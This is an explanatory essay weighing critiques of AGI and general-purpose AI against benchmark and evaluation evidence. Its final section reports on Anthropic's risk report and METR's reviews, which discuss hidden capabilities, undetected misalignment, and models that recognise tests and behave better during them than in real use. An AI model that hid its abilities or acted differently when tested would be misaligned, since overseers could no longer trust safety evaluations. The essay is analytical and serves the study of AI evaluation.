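The claim becomes unfalsifiable only if people protect it from the evidence. They can leave its terms undefined, as OpenAI's definition does when it refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying whether to count jobs, hours or wages. They can also excuse every failure, for example by blaming the user's wording or saying that the next version will succeed. Any one of these excuses may be true, but someone who would excuse any failure is no longer making a claim about what the system can do.

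Forecasts of AGI are also hard to test. Nobody can refute "AGI will arrive one day", because it has no deadline. According to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told President Trump in January 2025 to expect AGI within his term. That forecast has a deadline of January 2029, but people will still be able to dispute whether it came true unless Son says what would count as AGI.

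The definition in the leaked agreement, $100 billion in profit, is precise but has almost no construct validity as a measure of intelligence. An accountant could check whether a system had generated that much, but a company might reach the figure through clever marketing of a mediocre product.

Vague concepts can apply to real things. Nobody can say exactly how many trees make a forest, but the Amazon is still a forest. Engineers might one day build a machine that everyone recognised as AGI, even if they disagreed about borderline cases. The lack of a definition therefore doesn't show that AGI is impossible. It causes more trouble in laws, contracts and safety tests, where someone has to decide whether a system counts as AGI.

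Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to draw such lines in *Levels of AGI* (2023). After reviewing nine earlier definitions, they proposed rating systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system, for example, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. This improves on a yes-or-no question, but Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and how many a system must master, so anyone who applies their scheme faces the same problem as the designers of GLUE. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng agrees that AGI has become "a term of hype" but proposes a new test for it.

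In a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, including Margaret Mitchell of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, urge researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal" and to set specific goals instead. If one hospital wants to miss fewer fractures and another wants to shorten its waiting lists, even a perfect measure of general intelligence wouldn't show either one what to build. This argument is stronger than the objection that AGI is vaguely defined, because a good definition wouldn't answer it.

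### A purpose-built speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has built the kind of system these critics have in mind. It wanted to transcribe its decades of recordings of Māori speakers so that learners could use them, but few people had the skill to do this by hand. In 2018 the station ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read sentences aloud, and within ten days it had some 300 hours of speech with matching text, as Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review. The station knew where its data came from, and it wrote a licence that requires anyone using the data to pass the benefits back to Māori people.

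The test is to count the words the program gets wrong in new recordings, which doesn't require deciding whether it understands Māori. By 2024 it transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixed Māori and English with 82%, according to Nvidia, whose software the station used. An archivist can tell from these figures roughly how much correcting to expect, and the developers can tell that they need more recordings of mixed speech.

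Speech recognition is an unusually favourable example, however, because it would be much harder to write a test for "help with my homework". The station also started from free software that Mozilla had developed for speech recognition in general. It used its own data for its own purpose, but it relied on other people's adaptable algorithms, which Bender doesn't object to.

Small developers also have to compete with companies that promise general-purpose systems. Globaia repeats Gebru and Torres's account of Lesan AI, a start-up that builds machine translation for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer said investors had backed out because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages.

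### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of the risks, and the paper's listed authors replied within days.

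They agreed with some of the letter's requests, including watermarks for synthetic media, an idea they had raised in 2021. But they thought its warnings about powerful digital minds distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. Instead of a pause, they asked for regulation that would require companies to make clear when people were looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. These rules would have allowed general-purpose models but made it harder to sell one without knowing what was in it. They also rejected the idea that society could only choose how fast to develop AI, and wanted people to build machines that work for them instead of adapting society to the machines.

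## What defenders of general-purpose AI answer, and what the evidence shows

Defenders of general-purpose AI can point to its products without needing a perfect benchmark or an agreed definition of AGI. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises a single model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and building and testing a website. A developer who followed the critics' advice would have built several programs for these jobs.

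### The case for broad training

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, debated Bender in 2025 on whether chatbots really understand. He and his colleagues at Microsoft, where he then worked, had already made a case for generality in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They distrusted benchmarks, partly because the model might have seen the questions in training, so they made up odd tasks. They asked it for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also had it draw a unicorn by writing code for technical diagrams. The model did well on all three tasks, which it had not been built to do.

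Bubeck and his colleagues picked the tasks themselves, and other researchers had no access to that version of the model. Their examples show that it could do some very different tasks, but not how often it would succeed at tasks that someone else chose.

*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, argues that broad training might produce such a range of skills because what a system is trained to do doesn't limit what it learns. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet humans can also do calculus. Similarly, a program that gets good at predicting text about chemistry, law and cooking may learn patterns that are useful for much more than prediction.

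The reviewer also complains that the book considers only text prediction and ignores reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developers' software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This is the review's best point, because a model trained this way to write code learns from whether its code passes tests, as well as from which words tend to follow others.

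The reviewer also makes a weaker argument. He says human neurons link patterns too, so if linking patterns ruled out intelligence, people wouldn't be intelligent either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same point in 2022 when he tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender replies in her 2026 encyclopedia article that people have mistaken the metaphor of the brain as a computer for a fact. Descartes described the nervous system in terms of hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano, and twentieth-century scientists compared it to telecommunications. This history is a good reason not to assume that brains are computers, but it has little bearing on what chatbots can do, since a machine can do a person's job by different means.

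Professional reviewers disagreed about the book. According to the headlines Bender lists, *New Scientist* called it "a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble", while *The Guardian* described it as "debunking myths of the AI revolution". The hostile reviewer also finds it one-sided, objecting that it covers the harm chatbots might do in healthcare but not the good medical information they give people who might otherwise have none. This objection is fair, because anyone choosing a tool needs to compare it with what people would do without it. But he doesn't make that comparison either, since he praises the models for giving well-researched answers in seconds without asking how many are wrong.

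He also thinks the authors contradict themselves by calling AI useless while saying it will replace writers. Both claims can be true if employers will accept worse work for less money. Bender told *El Mundo* in December 2025 that companies can use AI as an excuse to harm workers in many ways.

### Can one system do unlike jobs well?

Much of the evidence comes from mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

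The olympiad models can't have memorised the solutions, because the organisers keep the problems secret until the contest. Their results show that a system can do difficult mathematics, but they don't refute Bender's claim that language models have no access to meaning. Graders check whether each step follows from the earlier ones, so a system could write a correct proof without knowing what a number is.

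The recent results are harder to reconcile with a claim Bender made in a November 2024 lecture. *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a report in The Student Life, quotes her as saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and says she compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. An olympiad proof has many steps, and one wrong step can invalidate it, so no model would solve five of the problems by luck.

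Bender may have meant, less literally, that the model is trained to produce likely text and that correct answers are a side effect. That was a reasonable description of GPT-3, but it doesn't fit models that developers have also trained, by reinforcement learning, to get checkable answers right.

IEEE Spectrum interviewed Bender in June 2026 about how the *Stochastic Parrots* paper looks five years later. In her encyclopedia article, she restates the paper's idea as an alternative explanation of test results. She describes a system that models how word forms are distributed and repeatedly produces a likely next word, while the people testing it interpret the output as reasoning. Because this version of the idea is about how the system works, a high score alone can't refute it.

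Researchers can still test whether a model uses shallow shortcuts, as Niven and Kao did by removing the cue words that BERT had relied on. New olympiad problems are a similar but less strict test, since they may closely resemble old ones. The gold-medal scores are evidence against shallow shortcuts, but they don't show how the models solved the problems.

Mathematics and physics calculations are unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks,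 study finds*.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better equipment probably explains part of that rise. The Decoder reports that each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. The model also mattered, because Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 6.3% in the same round of tests.

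Raji and colleagues could reply that this is another finite list that somebody chose, and that it omits work such as nursing and plumbing. But it avoids some of the faults they found in GLUE, because clients paid for these projects and the judges compare whole pieces of work. The results also give the critics some support, since a client who had hired Fable 5 for every project on the list would have had to redo or reject about 84% of them, and would have needed someone competent to identify which ones.

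The olympiad results also directly challenge Bender's statement in January 2026 that the programs sold as AI "are all separate systems", each built for a particular purpose. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two programs built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs reached the silver-medal standard. A year later the company did better with a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in English.

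That version of Gemini had some special preparation, including a collection of worked solutions and general advice on olympiad problems. The protein and chess programs that Bender cited are still purpose-built. But she was wrong to suggest that the label "AI" merely creates the illusion of one system doing such different things. One model can now hold a conversation, translate, write software and prove theorems.

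These results weaken one of the arguments in *Stochastic Parrots*. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell suspected in 2021 that building ever larger language models was taking the field in the wrong direction. Language models have since reached gold-medal level in mathematics, although developers changed the training methods as well as the size of the models. The paper's concerns about undocumented data, energy use and neglected languages don't depend on the models failing, and these results don't address them.

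Parts of *The AI Con* have aged worse. A hostile review quotes Bender and Hanna as calling ChatGPT "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete" and saying that what companies develop as AI "does not work" for most people in the world. The first claim now poorly describes what such systems can do. The second is harder to judge, because a model's skill at mathematics doesn't help someone whose language it handles badly. Judging their claims about who profits from AI and who does the hidden labour requires other evidence.

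The evidence weakens the 2021 benchmark paper least, because Raji, Bender, Paullada, Denton and Hanna argued that no benchmark could establish general ability, not that nobody could build a versatile system. Even enthusiasts qualify their claims about Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz notes that Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is far better at some things than others. Earlier in 2026, Kapoor and colleagues found similar unevenness in agents that could handle long programming projects but only much shorter tasks that involved operating a computer by sight. That gap may since have narrowed, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

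### Do broad scores predict real work?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied on it, with scores of 166 and 164. But Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone and trailed Fable 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks. A programmer who relied on the overall index would choose Astra, though Fable would probably be the better choice.

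Epoch then tried the models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which they marked by the standards they apply to people. The October round had eleven tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, so the index had predicted the result well in this case.

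A month later, the index was a poor predictor of performance on Epoch's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that the two newer models again roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models she tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

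The 17-point gap is weak evidence because it comes from so few tasks. If two models score the same on nine of eleven tasks, and one scores zero on the other two while its rival completes them perfectly, the gap is 18 points. The 17-point gap is also compatible with Zhu's finding that scores on some benchmarks predict most of the variation in others, because Zhu compared 96 configurations of widely varying quality, while Epoch's two models were both near the top. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability well among all adults but poorly among professionals, who are nearly all tall. A broad score can separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is much less useful for choosing between the two best.

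The choice of tasks also still affects which model wins. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their new benchmark, despite calling it bad at software engineering. Their 206 tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate to track the fields where the best models will matter most, and they criticise rival benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Raji and colleagues complained that earlier designers had no principle for choosing tasks. Kan and colleagues have one, but because it excludes government work, a civil servant would have good reason to prefer a different one.

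Narrow benchmarks have problems too. SWE-bench Verified tests one concrete job, fixing reported faults in existing software, and OpenAI paid software developers to check its 500 problems in 2024. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. The critics recommend well-defined tasks, but having one didn't protect this benchmark from leaks or bad marking.

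Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, has tried to get round the first problem by adding unpublished tasks. It extended GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. These are the top five models on Mercor's version, with their scores on the original:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
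| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Of these five models, Fable 5 did worst on the public tasks and best on the extended ones. Every score fell, perhaps because the extended tasks are harder, but that doesn't so easily explain why Fable 5 moved from last to first. The reason may be that some developers had tuned their models to tasks like the public ones, though Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests aren't enough.

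Kapoor and colleagues give a medical example of this pressure to guess. A model can raise its score on multiple-choice medical questions by always guessing, because a blank earns nothing. But guessing is dangerous in a clinic, where a doctor needs to know when the system has no good answer.

### Can anyone show that a general-purpose system is safe?

Gebru and Torres argued that engineers can't properly test a system for safety if nobody can say what it is for. Anthropic nonetheless tried to assess one kind of danger in detail in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which considers whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (acting on aims their developers didn't intend). The report breaks the argument into claims that readers can examine separately, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment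 is very unlikely.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, though only as their best guess. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based this "relatively lightweight" review on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

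The argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm may be sound, but someone has to keep measuring what the model can do. In November METR published a second review of the risk from models that automate AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

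METR's reviews support Gebru and Torres's conclusion better than their reasoning. Gebru and Torres were worried about uses that nobody had thought to test. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes a different problem, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in actual use. Even a complete list of the model's uses wouldn't solve this problem, which nobody worries about with Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser.

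The 2021 benchmark paper may be more relevant here than Gebru and Torres's argument. METR's reassurance depends on knowing what the models can't do across everything they might try, and a finite set of tests is weak evidence for that. As Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, an agent may also fail a test for reasons largely unrelated to its ability. To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, developers therefore need better measurements of general ability than the ones the critics attacked.

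But METR did reach a judgement and gave reasons others can dispute, which it could not have done if such systems were untestable. Whether "probably low" is good enough depends on how bad the harm would be. Most people would accept that assurance about a spell-checker, but not about a system that might cause a catastrophe.

The evidence is also awkward for some of the critics. When Bender and her listed co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* answered the pause letter in 2023, they treated its warnings about powerful digital minds as a distraction from present harms. In its review, METR couldn't confidently rule out a similar danger, so anyone who cites that review as proof that general-purpose systems are untestable also has to take the danger seriously.
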